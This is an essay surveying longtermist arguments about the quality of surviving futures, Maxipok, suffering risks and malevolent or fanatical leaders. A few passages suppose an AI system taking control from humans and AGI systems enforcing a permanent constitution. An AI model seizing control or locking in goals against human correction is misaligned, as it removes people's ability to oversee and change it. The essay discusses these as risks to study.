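Their low estimate of $F$ depends heavily, though not entirely, on the assumption that value keeps growing with size. If value is total well-being, a future in one solar system is worth very little compared with one that fills the reachable universe, which has about 20 billion galaxies. On that view, even an ideal society throughout the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future.

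Other errors don't depend on scale. Suppose the utopia relies on the labour of digital minds that have experiences. If their owners can treat them however they like, most of the beings in this society may have far worse lives than they could have had. But if digital minds can vote, they may soon outnumber humans and take control, which on some moral views would destroy most of what matters. People could also be wrong about what makes a life go well. A future full of blissful minds with no friends or knowledge would be nearly perfect if only pleasure matters, but a terrible waste if friendship and knowledge matter too.

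MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, so a very low score on any one of them makes the whole product low. In their toy model, each factor is an independent random number between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03, while a future at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48.

This average depends heavily on the assumption that the factors are independent. If all five always had the same score, the average would be one-sixth, or 0.17, more than five times as high. Real factors would probably fall somewhere in between, since a society that thinks carefully about digital minds is likely to think carefully about other things too. This correlation makes the toy model too pessimistic, and it suggests that improving how a society thinks could raise several scores at once.

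### What could make a lock-in go better

MacAskill thinks people should act as if they have almost no idea what the best futures look like, so he doesn't want anyone to choose a utopia now. His goal is what he calls viatopia, a state from which society can guide itself towards the best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be.

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Guive Assadi describe several moments when humanity might lose options for its future. One is the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. Others are the founding of a permanent world government, the first laws on the rights of digital minds, and the division of resources in space.

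MacAskill and Moorhouse propose changing when moments of lock-in happen, as well as the choices people make at them. Governments could slow the development of AGI, or temporarily ban anyone from claiming resources beyond Earth. Delay gives people time for moral reflection, perhaps with help from AI, but they point out that waiting isn't always better. People who bargain while they are still fairly poor may be content with a modest share, but once they are extremely rich, they may want a share of everything that remains.

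Diversity of power matters because the right values may be rare. If one person in a hundred holds them, a ruler picked at random has a 1% chance of doing so, while a council of 100 random people has a 63% chance of including at least one. (Rulers are not a random sample, and people who fight their way to absolute power may well have worse values than average.)

A few members with the right values could then trade with the rest. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia, while a small group wants to create as much well-being as possible across the universe. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes the other galaxies, both get nearly everything they want. Trade helps much less when two groups each want all the resources for incompatible purposes, such as worshipping different gods. Threats could also eliminate the gains from trade, if a group threatened to create something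 its rivals found horrible unless they met its demands.

MacAskill and Assadi's remaining factor is the character of the people who design the institutions. They want responsible and humble designers rather than ideologues or would-be dictators. This is sensible, but it may be the hardest factor to improve deliberately, because someone who wants permanent power has good reason to appear humble until they have it.

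### Maxipok and the claim behind it

Bostrom's Maxipok rule would give most of these proposals a low priority, because it counts only the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Bostrom had earlier argued that utilitarians who want the greatest total well-being should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four".

Bostrom also wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful if many plausible futures lie in between. MacAskill and Assadi use the name "Dichotomy" for the claim that futures divide this way. In their precise version, nearly all the probability lies in two clusters, one near zero value and one at some very high value, and no action can move the future outside them.

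If Dichotomy is true, improving a surviving future can only raise its value within the upper cluster. Suppose surviving futures are all worth between 0.9 and 1, with an average of 0.95. If existential risk is one in six, removing it adds about 0.16 to expected value, while making every surviving future perfect adds only 0.04. But if the risk is just 1%, removing it adds less than 0.01, while perfecting the survivors adds 0.05. So Maxipok also depends on there being enough existential risk that people can remove.

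Owen Cotton-Barratt, who coined "existential hope" with Ord, objected that MacAskill and Assadi had chosen too easy a target. In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, he pointed out that Bostrom offered Maxipok as a rule of thumb, which can't be false and should be judged by how often it is good advice compared with other rules.

MacAskill and Assadi attack a much stronger claim, that in the highest-stakes decisions, any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best at reducing existential risk. A few good counterexamples would refute this, but a rule of thumb could survive them. Cotton-Barratt also complained that they never show that people who followed their suggestions would do better, on average, than people who followed Maxipok. That criticism seems right, and a funder would need that comparison.

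Another commenter on the EA Forum version of *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, defended the Maxipok rule. They argued that America, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but are much less likely to agree on which values to make permanent. This is a good reason to be wary of anyone who wants to steer a lock-in towards particular values. It is a weaker objection to postponing lock-in, since governments that disagree about the best future may all prefer a delay to having a rival's values locked in.

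### Would societies converge on good values?

Bostrom supported Dichotomy by suggesting that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best path. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which captures objects that come close enough while others escape. On this view, a civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of what is possible would eventually achieve perhaps 90%.

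Their main counterexample is an immortal dictator. Nothing guarantees that such a ruler would find out what is good, or care about it. A dictator who suspected that moral arguments might change their mind could make sure never to hear any.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also take little reassurance from existing moral agreement. Nearly everyone values health and wealth, but those help with almost any goal, so people can agree on them while disagreeing about what life is for. Some agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president announced a revelation against it after intense pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and their views may move further apart as they do more, just as two walkers who leave the same spot are still close together after ten metres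 but may be very far apart after a hundred miles.

Optimists can point to the abolition of slavery and the growth of women's rights. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that the victims of those wrongs could protest, strike and argue for themselves, whereas chickens can't, and digital minds might not complain if their designers made them enjoy servitude. This reply is strong because it identifies a cause of past progress that may be missing in future cases. But pressure from victims isn't the only cause of progress, since many abolitionists had never been slaves and people already campaign for chickens.

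MacAskill and Moorhouse rely most on an argument about the nature of morality. If there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion, careful thinkers might discover them, but the facts could be so strange that few people would want to act on them. If there are no such facts, people who start with different moral views have little reason to end up agreeing. Even two people who want to maximise pleasure would have to agree on which experiences, in which kinds of mind, produce the most of it.

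A commenter on *Against Maxipok* suggested that people who want to do whatever is morally best, whatever that turns out to be, would share their evidence, and that their opinions would then converge, as mathematical results on agreement suggest. By contrast, someone who simply wants to help chickens and someone who simply wants to help cows could share all their evidence and still disagree about what to do. But the best-known of these results assume that everyone starts with the same prior probabilities, which in ethics is close to assuming the convergence that the argument is meant to prove.

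### Quasilinear preferences

Wealth provides a different argument for convergence. Suppose a person's preferences have the form

$$U = f(x) + g(y),$$

where $x$ is what they spend on themselves and $y$ is what they spend on moral goods. The function $f$ is strictly concave, which means that each extra dollar spent on oneself adds less than the one before. The function $g$ is roughly linear, so the thousandth life saved matters about as much as the first. Economists call such preferences quasilinear.

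For example, a person might get utility $f(x) = \ln x$ from spending $x$ dollars on themselves and $g(y) = y/10^7$ from spending $y$ dollars on moral goods. An extra dollar spent on themselves adds $1/x$, and an extra dollar spent on moral goods adds one ten-millionth, so they spend their first $10 million on themselves and everything after that on moral goods. With $20 million they give half, and with $1 billion they give 99%. If their moral preference were only a tenth as strong, the threshold would rise to $100 million, but they would still give away 90% of a billion. So in a rich enough civilisation, moral goals should receive nearly all the resources, as long as most people care about them at least a little.

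*Beyond Existential Risk* accepts much of this but argues that the money need not go to anything good. Selfish desires can also be linear, as when someone wants to live as long as possible or collect galaxies. Someone who wants to be the richest person alive only needs more than everyone else, but many people with that desire could compete without limit. Moral preferences can also be mistaken, and people might spend the resources of whole star systems on temples to their god.

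MacAskill and Moorhouse also looked at how today's billionaires behave. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. But they save or reinvest most of their income, and giving may make up 20% to 50% of what they spend. The 6% figure is therefore weak evidence against the theory until someone knows where the savings will eventually go.

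### A ceiling on value

Dichotomy could also be true because good futures are easy to achieve. On some views, the value of an outcome is

$$V = f\left(\sum_i v_i\right),$$

where $v_i$ is the well-being of person $i$ and $f$ rises towards a ceiling that it never reaches. One such function is the hyperbolic tangent. If a common-sense utopia had a total well-being of 2 in suitable units, its value would be $\tanh 2 \approx 0.96$, and a civilisation a billion times larger could add only the last 4%. Almost any decent surviving future would then be close to the best possible one.

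A ceiling on value fits common intuitions well. Few people would give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a gamble with a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something better, no matter how much better.

MacAskill and Assadi reply that the ceiling would have to be in a convenient range, low enough for most surviving futures to come near it but high enough that the present world hasn't. The view also makes today's choices depend on how well life is going for aliens, because their well-being counts toward the total. If the universe contains a vast number of them, humanity can change the total only slightly, and any smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch. Doubling humanity's contribution would then nearly double the value it adds, as if there were no ceiling.

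Someone could avoid this by applying the ceiling only to the difference humanity makes. But a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad, so badness probably has no floor. Some futures would then have values far below zero, spread over an enormous range instead of falling into two clusters. On some versions of this view, even humanity's survival becomes bad in expectation. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* doubted that many lives would be worse than death, because people who preferred death could choose it. That may be true of free adults, but not of farm animals or of digital minds that can't switch themselves off.

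Limiting how bad things can get doesn't solve the problem if happiness and suffering have separate limits. Suppose the happiness of one star system is enough to get halfway to the upper limit, and by symmetry, the misery of one star system is enough to get halfway to the lower limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a civilisation spread across $10^{22}$ stars could then lose half its value because of suffering around just one of them.

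The version that best supports Dichotomy subtracts suffering from happiness before it applies the ceiling. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that this version makes a good future easy to achieve, but find its consequences strange. If a million galaxies of misery exactly cancelled out many more galaxies of happiness, one additional happy star system would turn a worthless future into a mostly great one. This is a good reason to doubt the view, though not a decisive one, because views with no ceiling also have strange consequences, including preferring the 0.1% gamble.

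### If the best uses of resources are far better than the rest

The remaining defence of Dichotomy starts from "valorium", meaning whatever produces the most moral value per unit of resources. If everything else people might plausibly make is worth less than a thousandth as much, a future either produces valorium or is worth almost nothing by comparison. This argument doesn't depend on convergence or a ceiling.

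People's reports of their own lives give some support to the idea that some experiences are far more intense than others. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perception of light, sound and weight roughly follows a logarithmic law, so a large increase in a stimulus produces only a modest increase in sensation. If pleasure works the same way, extremely intense pleasures should be rare.

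MacAskill and Assadi also ask readers to choose between ten years as good as the best moments of their lives and three days of the best experience any mind could have, followed by neutral experience for the rest of the ten years. Three days is just under a thousandth of ten years, so readers should choose the three days if the best possible experience is well over a thousand times better than their own best moments. Most people would hesitate, but they can't imagine the experience they would be turning down, and evolution had no reason to give humans the greatest possible capacity for joy. MacAskill and Assadi conclude that nobody should be confident either way.

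This agnosticism is hard to reconcile with the 2025 series, in which MacAskill and Moorhouse think it likely that the best uses of resources are far better than most others. They use this to argue that great futures are a narrow target. But the better the best uses are, the closer the average surviving future is to zero in value, and the more the range of futures looks like Bostrom's two clusters.

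Cotton-Barratt is sympathetic to a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most lock-ins that lead away from the best outcomes would leave humanity with less than a tenth of the value it could otherwise have had. He would count each of these as an existential catastrophe. MacAskill expects survivors to achieve only 5% to 10% of what is possible, so by Cotton-Barratt's standard, many of the futures that MacAskill calls survival are catastrophes. Preventing a bad lock-in would then reduce existential risk, so someone following Maxipok would try to do it. On that reading, the two sides disagree in practice mainly about futures of intermediate value, since Maxipok gives no reason to prefer a future worth 90% of what is possible to one worth 30%.

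### Divided resources and uncertain values

MacAskill and Assadi give two general reasons to expect intermediate futures. The first is that different groups may divide up the resources. If people who make valorium control 30% of the universe, the future is worth about 30% of the maximum, even if everyone else produces almost nothing of value. Raising their share to 31% before the division would then add about one percentage point, without preventing a catastrophe.

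A commenter on *Against Maxipok* pointed out that dividing resources among very many groups could have the opposite effect. Suppose each group has an independent 10% chance of using its resources well. The share of resources used well then has a standard deviation of about 9.5 percentage points with ten equal groups, but only 0.3 points with 10,000. With that many groups, almost every surviving future would be worth about 10%, and the main thing left to influence would be whether humanity survives until the division.

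This objection rules out only the variation that comes from luck. If a better education system or a longer period of reflection raised every group's chance from 10% to 11%, the average would rise by one percentage point however many groups there were. The objection is much stronger against efforts to improve the values of a single group.

The other general reason is uncertainty about Dichotomy. Someone who gives it a 70% chance of being true, and thinks futures otherwise vary smoothly, still considers intermediate futures fairly likely. Work on the quality of the future therefore keeps about 30% of the value it would have if Dichotomy were certainly false.

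However, the best futures might be far more valuable if Dichotomy is true, in which case Dichotomy should get more weight. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that this reasoning has no natural stopping point. If a view on which valorium is a thousand times better than other things deserves extra weight, a view on which it is 100,000 times better deserves even more, and so on. Unless confidence falls as fast as the stakes rise, the most extreme view always dominates. This is a good reason to distrust the method, but there is no agreed way to compare stakes across moral theories.

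### Do effects wash out?

This view assumes that people can change the far future in lasting ways. Many longtermists doubt that they can. Empires fall and moral views change, so a slightly better constitution today may make no difference in a million years. Extinction looks like an exception because it is permanent.

MacAskill thinks there is a more than 50% chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation if humans died out but most other mammals survived. Even if none did, he thinks there is roughly a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. If these civilisations were as good as humanity's on average, preventing extinction would be worth about 75% less than if no other civilisation would replace humanity's.

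AI takeover is an even harder case for the sceptic. An AI system that took control from humans would probably build its own civilisation, so calling the takeover a long-run disaster means judging that this civilisation would be worse than ours. MacAskill asks why someone who can make that judgement can't also judge whether American or Chinese dominance this century would lead to a better future. The sceptic could answer that two human futures may resemble each other much more than either resembles an AI-controlled one, but this doesn't help much if human futures vary as much in value as MacAskill and Moorhouse believe.

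The philosopher Christian Tarsney gave the objection a mathematical form in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023). In his model, an action slightly raises the chance that the world will be in some good state, such as containing an intelligent civilisation. Later events can cancel this effect. A disaster might destroy the civilisation that the action saved, or a new intelligent species might have evolved anyway. If such events happen at a constant rate of $r$ per year, the chance that the action still makes a difference after $t$ years is $e^{-rt}$.

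Suppose the good state is worth $v$ per year. Over unlimited time, the expected value of being in it because of the action is

$$\int_0^\infty ve^{-rt}\,dt = \frac{v}{r}.$$

At one nullifying event per thousand years, a lasting improvement is worth a thousand years of benefit. Now suppose instead that civilisation spreads through space at a constant speed. The volume it occupies, and roughly the value it produces, grows with the cube of time. The total becomes

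$$\int_0^\infty kt^3e^{-rt}\,dt = \frac{6k}{r^4},$$

where $k$ sets the scale. Reducing $r$ to a tenth of its value now multiplies the total by 10,000.

Nobody knows $r$, and the average benefit depends mostly on the chance that $r$ is very low. Suppose someone is 99% sure that $r$ is one in a thousand per year, but thinks there is a 1% chance that it is one in a million. Even without expansion into space, the benefit lasts 10,990 years on average, and 91% of this comes from the unlikely case. Tarsney concluded that the case for longtermism looks robust for people who simply maximise expected value. On some plausible assumptions, though, it depends on tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs, which many people don't want to base their decisions on.

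### Technologies that could make effects last

MacAskill in effect answers the washing-out objection by saying that new technology could make $r$ very small. Until now, everyone who wanted to control the future has faced the obstacles Caplan described for dictators, such as death and outside influence. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always comes to rest.

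The most important mechanism is an institution enforced by AGI. MacAskill and Assadi cite work by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, who argue that an AGI could maintain a constitution indefinitely. It could store exact copies of itself in many places and reload the original to check whether its goals had drifted, whereas a human institution can't compare its current members with exact copies of its founders.

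People might also gain more control over their successors. They could live indefinitely, design the next generation's values, or modify their own minds so their views never changed. A civilisation that had discovered nearly everything would no longer face upheavals from new inventions.

Space could also make the division of power permanent. Attackers would have to cross the enormous distances between stars, and defenders could surround themselves with clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever an attacker wanted to seize. If defence is much easier than attack, whoever first settles a star system may keep it indefinitely, along with whatever values they brought.

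A short-lived advantage might grow into a permanent one. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a dictator who can hold power for only ten years, uses that time to secure another 20, and reaches AGI before the 20 years are up. They think a lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. MacAskill also expects uncertainty about the future's value, measured by variance, to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. Both estimates are personal judgements rather than model results.

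A commenter on *Against Maxipok* questioned whether even an AGI would stay the same. It would keep learning, and new evidence could change its plans and perhaps the meaning of the concepts in its goals. An AGI told to protect "persons" might understand that word very differently after a million years. Rational agents also sometimes act at random, which could occasionally give an AGI's subjects a chance to escape.

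Even slow drift would matter a lot, because a harm that ends early reduces the value of the long-run future only slightly. If an AGI-enforced regime had a one in 100,000 chance of breaking down each year, it would last 100,000 years on average. If it made life 5% worse for that long and civilisation lasted 500 million years, the future would lose about one part in 100,000 of its value. MacAskill and Assadi use the term "grand challenge" only for events that change the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand, so this regime's effect would be 100 times too small to qualify unless it permanently changed what came after it.

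### The long reflection

In Ord's strategy, humanity first reaches existential security and then works out what future would be best, a stage he calls the long reflection. In *The Precipice*, he says that people should be confident about the general direction before each irreversible step, but they wouldn't have to finish the reflection before doing anything else. If some disagreements proved impossible to settle, they would look for the best compromise between the remaining views.

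Humanity might lose little by waiting. If civilisation lasts a million years, a thousand years of reflection takes up a thousandth of that time. Even if those thousand years are worth nothing in themselves, the reflection is worthwhile if it makes the rest more than about 0.1% better. But humanity has to reduce existential risk first, as Ord proposes, because at a risk of 0.1% a year it would have only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years of reflection.

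Humanity may not be able to reach existential security before it reflects on its values. If AGI arrives within a few decades, the first lock-in could come well before existential security, and people would have to do much of their reflecting while the danger was still high. This is one reason MacAskill and Assadi care so much about timing. MacAskill treats the long reflection as only one possible form of viatopia.

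A commenter on *Against Maxipok* thinks reflection matters more than any other factor on their list. In this view, the value of a surviving future depends mostly on whether humanity sets up a comprehensive process of reflection, and on what share of resources it then uses as that process recommends. Diversity of power and good character would matter mainly because they make such a process more likely. This fits the toy model in which value is the product of several factors, because humanity is very unlikely to get every factor right by luck.

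Someone would still have to stop impatient people from acting first. A single country that began settling other star systems could make its values permanent while everyone else was still thinking. Preventing this everywhere might take the kind of global authority that Bostrom's critics fear. Whoever ran the process could also influence its result by choosing the participants or the AI systems that advise them. A temporary ban on claiming resources in space would need much less authority than a worldwide pause on irreversible decisions, and governments could agree to it before anyone was able to break it.

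## The factors proposed by those who want above all to prevent suffering

MacAskill worries mainly that a surviving civilisation would miss most of the good it could achieve. Some longtermists worry more that it would create suffering on an enormous scale. They want above all to prevent such outcomes, known as s-risks, and they have their own account of which conditions matter.

Tobias Baumann listed four such factors in *Risk factors for s-risks* (2019), an essay on the blog of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), whose researchers study how to reduce suffering. He focuses on factors because he finds individual scenarios too speculative. Nobody knows what kinds of minds will exist in a thousand years, or who will have power over them. But weak law enforcement would make many scenarios worse, so people can try to strengthen enforcement without knowing which scenario would otherwise occur.

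Baumann took the idea from disaster prevention, where bad governance doesn't cause an earthquake but can make the damage much worse. He therefore counts anything that increases the probability *or* the magnitude of an s-risk, whereas Ord measures only probability. For someone who wants to minimise expected suffering, halving the suffering in a future dystopia is as good as halving the dystopia's probability.

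Baumann's book *Avoiding the Worst* (2022) argues for giving priority to s-risks. According to Rozas (2023), in *Review of the book*, the argument rests on two claims: that the risks aren't negligible and that present actions can make them more or less likely. The factors mostly bear on the second claim, because they give people something to change now.

### Baumann's four factors

Advanced technology is the most basic factor, since a civilisation without it probably couldn't create suffering on an astronomical scale. Space settlement and computers powerful enough to run simulations containing digital minds could both multiply the number of beings who can suffer. Baumann borrows Bostrom's urn of inventions, but uses its black balls to represent technologies that make it much easier to create suffering or give someone a new reason to do so.

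He thinks the order in which technologies arrive matters less for s-risks than for existential risks. Humanity could die out on the way to advanced technology, so a great deal depends on what comes first. Most of the suffering in an s-risk would come later, when civilisation has every possible technology. But the order can affect who is in charge by then. If a dictator gets the tools for permanent rule before anyone can create digital minds, the dictator will decide how to treat those minds.

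The next factor is lack of effort. Baumann thinks people could avert most s-risks if they tried hard enough, but they might not try. Humanity usually deals with dangers as they arise, and some s-risks may be impossible to stop once the suffering has begun. Developers in a race may skip precautions they would otherwise take. Powerful people may also understand the danger and not care, especially if the victims are animals or digital minds.

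One precaution Baumann mentions is to give an AI system a surrogate goal, which means making it care about something trivial as much as it cares about its owner's real interests. Anyone who wanted to extort the system could then threaten the trivial thing, and nobody would suffer if they carried out the threat. Designers would have to do this before anyone made a threat, which is why he puts so much weight on foresight.

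More compassion should reduce s-risks in which suffering is a by-product of something else, as it is in factory farming. But Baumann warns that it might increase the suffering people cause deliberately, presumably because a threat to hurt others works best on someone who cares about them.

Inadequate security and law enforcement is a factor because some people will want to harm others, and even a functioning state may be unable to stop them in time. The worst case is a complete breakdown of the rule of law. This factor overlaps with Bostrom's semi-anarchic default condition. Baumann is unsure how anyone would police powerful AI agents if they became widespread. A single world power might remove the problem, but the people and countries that existed before it would shape its goals.

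Finally, values may become polarised. A faction with nothing in common with its rivals may ignore their moral concerns, including any concern about suffering. It may also refuse compromises that would prevent a lot of suffering while requiring it to give up little, and its conflicts are more likely to escalate. The further apart people's values are, the more likely somebody's values are terrible. Deep disagreement is less dangerous when people tolerate each other, for instance because they are unsure that their own values are right.

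### Why one healthy condition may be enough

Baumann guesses that a world with all four factors would be more than four times as bad as a world with only one, because one good condition can partly make up for several bad ones. Without advanced technology, even a lawless, divided and indifferent world can cause only limited suffering. In a polarised world where few people care about s-risks, enforcing a basic rule against deliberate harm might still prevent the worst outcomes.

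His most interesting example is a technologically advanced world in which few people care about suffering but the government seeks a fair compromise between everyone's values. He thinks even a little concern could prevent a lot of suffering there, because technology might make it easy to avoid. Better methods of stunning animals before slaughter are a modest example.

If this is right, people who can't fix everything may do best to protect whichever condition is easiest to maintain. A factor could also look harmless for a long time and become dangerous only when the others get worse.

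The argument is strongest for technology, which limits what anyone can do, and weaker for good government. According to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, factory farming kills hundreds of billions of animals a year. The practice flourishes in peaceful democracies with capable police, where many people say they care about animals. Technology and indifference seem to be enough to sustain it, probably because political compromises are made between voters, and animals can't vote. Digital minds might be in the same position.

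Nobody can test the claim directly, because no s-risk has occurred yet, but historical atrocities offer an indirect test. The essay on fanaticism counts 116 episodes of mass violence since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people. The ten worst account for 181 million of the 266 million deaths, or 68%. We would expect this pattern if several bad conditions multiplied each other's effects, but other processes also produce it.

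A better test would be to rate many countries on Baumann's four factors at regular intervals and check whether later harm rises faster than the number of bad conditions. The test would have to include countries where conditions were bad but no atrocity followed, which a list of atrocities leaves out.

### Space settlement and strong defences

Ord and Bostrom would recognise most of Baumann's concerns. His list departs from theirs mainly on space and defence.

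MacAskill and Moorhouse's low estimate of how well survivors will do depends heavily on the value of settling other galaxies. But settlement multiplies suffering as well as happiness. Suppose 99% of the beings in a settled universe have good lives, and the other 1% have lives that are equally bad. Someone who gives equal weight to happiness and suffering would think this universe very good, but someone who gives suffering more than 99 times as much weight would prefer an empty one, and would think that settling twice as many stars made things twice as bad.

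The disagreement about space is partly ethical and partly about how common misery would be. If only one being in a million had a terrible life, suffering would need almost a million times the weight of happiness to make the settled universe worse than an empty one. Baumann says that settlement raises the stakes, not that it is bad.

Baumann thinks strong defence may be an even greater source of s-risks than strong offence, although people usually consider it a benefit because it protects them from attack. If nobody can successfully attack a ruler's territory, no outside power can force the ruler to stop mistreating the beings inside it.

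History gives this argument some support. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* points out that foreign armies brought down the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge, while Stalin and Mao kept power until they died. North Korea has a GDP of only about $30 billion, but its government has been able to abuse its people for decades, partly because it could do enormous damage to anyone who intervened. The distances between galaxies could make it even harder to intervene against a future tyrant.

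The essay adds that outsiders may not want to intervene even when they can. They may respect other countries' sovereignty, care little about distant victims or doubt that digital minds can suffer at all. In that case, weaker defences wouldn't help the victims.

Dividing power, which MacAskill and Assadi argue for, gives rare bad values a better chance of some power, just as it does rare good ones. If one potential ruler in a hundred is cruel, a hundred randomly chosen rulers with equal territories have a 63% chance of including at least one cruel ruler, compared with 1% for a single ruler. The expected share of the universe under cruel rule is 1% in both cases. But 1% of the reachable universe is about 200 million galaxies, so for someone focused on suffering, dividing power makes a catastrophe smaller but much more likely.

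Division among rulers reduces expected suffering only if the others can stop the cruel ruler or persuade them to change. Strong defence makes it very difficult to stop the cruel ruler. The others could still pay the cruel ruler to change, but this might encourage others to threaten cruelty in the hope of payment.

None of this justifies leaving countries vulnerable. If attack is easy, governments have a reason to strike first, and escalating conflict is one of the main ways an s-risk could happen. It would be better for countries to agree on how rulers must treat the minds under their control, and to do so while other countries can still enforce the agreement.

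### Leaders with malevolent traits

A year after the original list, Althaus and Baumann, in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), argued that the personality of leaders is a broad risk factor too. They focus on four traits that psychologists call the dark tetrad:

- **Machiavellianism:** manipulating and deceiving others for one's own ends, with little regard for morality.
- **Narcissism:** an inflated sense of one's own importance and a need for admiration.
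- **Psychopathy:** callousness, boldness and a lack of empathy or guilt, often with impulsive behaviour.
- **Sadism:** pleasure in other people's pain.

Many people have these traits to a slight degree, but Althaus and Baumann call someone "malevolent" only if at least some of the traits are very strong.

Their main historical examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao, who were all directly involved in some of the greatest atrocities in history. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims, and Mao enjoyed watching torture. Hitler had the men who plotted to kill him in 1944 hanged with piano wire, and according to his minister Albert Speer, he watched the film of their deaths repeatedly.

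Such people may also be more likely than others to gain power, because they want it more. Next Big Idea Club's *Most people are good a few are dangerous* adds that people choosing leaders mistake confidence for competence, which helps narcissists, even though strong evidence shows that narcissistic leaders harm their teams' performance.

Althaus and Baumann think malevolent leaders would worsen many other factors. Such leaders might spread extremist ideologies, weaken public institutions and make war between great powers more likely. They might take reckless risks in a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis, or ignore warning signs while developing powerful AI. A malevolent dictator's permanent rule would be an s-risk as well as an existential catastrophe, since nobody could restrain their cruelty.

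The evidence for these links is mixed. Althaus and Baumann cite a study in which American presidents who scored higher on altruism were less likely to use military force, but they describe the overall evidence as fairly weak and are only "somewhat confident" in the links.

The correlation between cruel leaders and atrocities could also have other explanations. Historians may notice more signs of cruelty in leaders who did great harm. Power may make people crueller. Political instability could both cause atrocities and help ruthless people rise, because people who are reluctant to murder or betray their rivals tend to lose struggles for power. Cruel leaders and atrocities would then occur together even if the leaders' personalities made no difference.

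Althaus and Baumann reply by comparing leaders with similar ideologies. Khrushchev and Gorbachev were Marxist-Leninists like Stalin but did far less harm. This is good evidence that ideology alone doesn't determine how much harm a leader does. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of personality, because Khrushchev and Gorbachev also governed a richer and more settled country than Stalin did.

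They concede that fanatical ideologies have probably affected history much more than leaders' personalities have. They work on personality anyway because tens of millions of people already oppose dangerous ideologies or defend the rule of law, while very few try to keep malevolent people out of power.

### Screening and its dangers

Their most distinctive proposal is a test for malevolence that is hard to cheat. Clever people can lie on a questionnaire. Former colleagues might give better evidence, and brain scans might one day show whether someone enjoys seeing others in pain. However, to develop such a scan, researchers would need to study people known to be malevolent. Most of those people have a diagnosis or a criminal record, but the most dangerous malevolent people have enough self-control to avoid both.

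Even a good test would make many mistakes. Suppose it detects 90% of malevolent candidates but also wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If one candidate in a hundred is malevolent, only about 15% of the people flagged will be malevolent. If malevolent people are so keen on power that they make up a tenth of the candidates, the figure rises to 67%. A positive result might justify a closer look at someone's past, but it would be a poor reason to ban them from office.

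Governments could also abuse such a test by declaring their opponents psychopaths. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge this danger but think a trusted test could have helped against someone like Hitler. Many people suspected what he was, but without objective evidence others could dismiss the accusation as slander. Their examples of misjudgement include Churchill, who thought Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler but believed his own trust in Stalin was justified.

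Althaus and Baumann also make proposals about future technology. If scientists learn to copy human brains onto computers, they should screen for dark traits in the first people they copy, since those copies might have enormous influence. Althaus and Baumann propose the same screening for anyone whose judgements guide the training of powerful AI. If parents start to choose embryos for intelligence, Althaus and Baumann would want them to avoid embryos with the very highest genetic scores for dark traits. They warn that a government could use the same technique to breed obedient citizens, and they think it is too early to campaign publicly for selecting embryos against dark traits.

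Democracy and the separation of powers are much safer remedies, because they limit what a malevolent leader can do without requiring anyone to identify that leader in advance. But many other people already support them. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from malevolent actors* lists the problem as "sometimes recommended" and says that the organisation knows of fewer promising opportunities there than in its top priorities.

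### From cruel leaders to fanatical movements

More recent work has shifted some attention from leaders to their followers. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines a fanatic as someone who is absolutely certain, believes humanity is divided into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and is willing to use any means, including brutal violence. Unlike the typical psychopath, a fanatic may be sincere and ready to die for their cause. The two problems still overlap, because the leaders of fanatical movements have almost always had strong dark traits.

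The essay estimates that fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, and that fanatical groups and governments caused 69% of all deaths from mass violence in that period. Part of this result is true by definition, because anyone who commits mass murder for a cause has shown a willingness to use brutal violence, and so already meets much of the definition of a fanatic.

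In the EA Forum discussion of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, one critic argued that a confident liberal ideology can also do great harm, citing the massacres of 1965–66 in Indonesia, in which 500,000 to a million people died with Western encouragement. The reply was that fanatical anti-communism drove those killings and that the United States had betrayed its own principles. Another critic objected that Marxists also say Stalin betrayed their principles.

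The defence was that liberal democracies have to evade their own safeguards to do such things, for instance by hiding operations from Congress, whereas Leninism removes the safeguards on purpose. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that fanaticism explains the deaths. If anyone who supports a massacre out of hatred for an enemy counts as a fanatic, the theory fits almost any political massacre.

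The essay also reports a survey of 1,084 people about punishment. Some respondents agreed that if hell didn't exist, people should create it to punish evil people with extreme suffering forever. They also chose "forever" when asked separately how long evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserved this. The share of respondents who gave all three answers was 11% to 14% in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19% to 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

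If the six countries had equal samples, each had only about 180 respondents, so any of these figures could easily be wrong by five percentage points. Some respondents may also not have meant what they said. Even so, the answers are a reason to doubt that everyone would reject astronomical suffering once they understood it.

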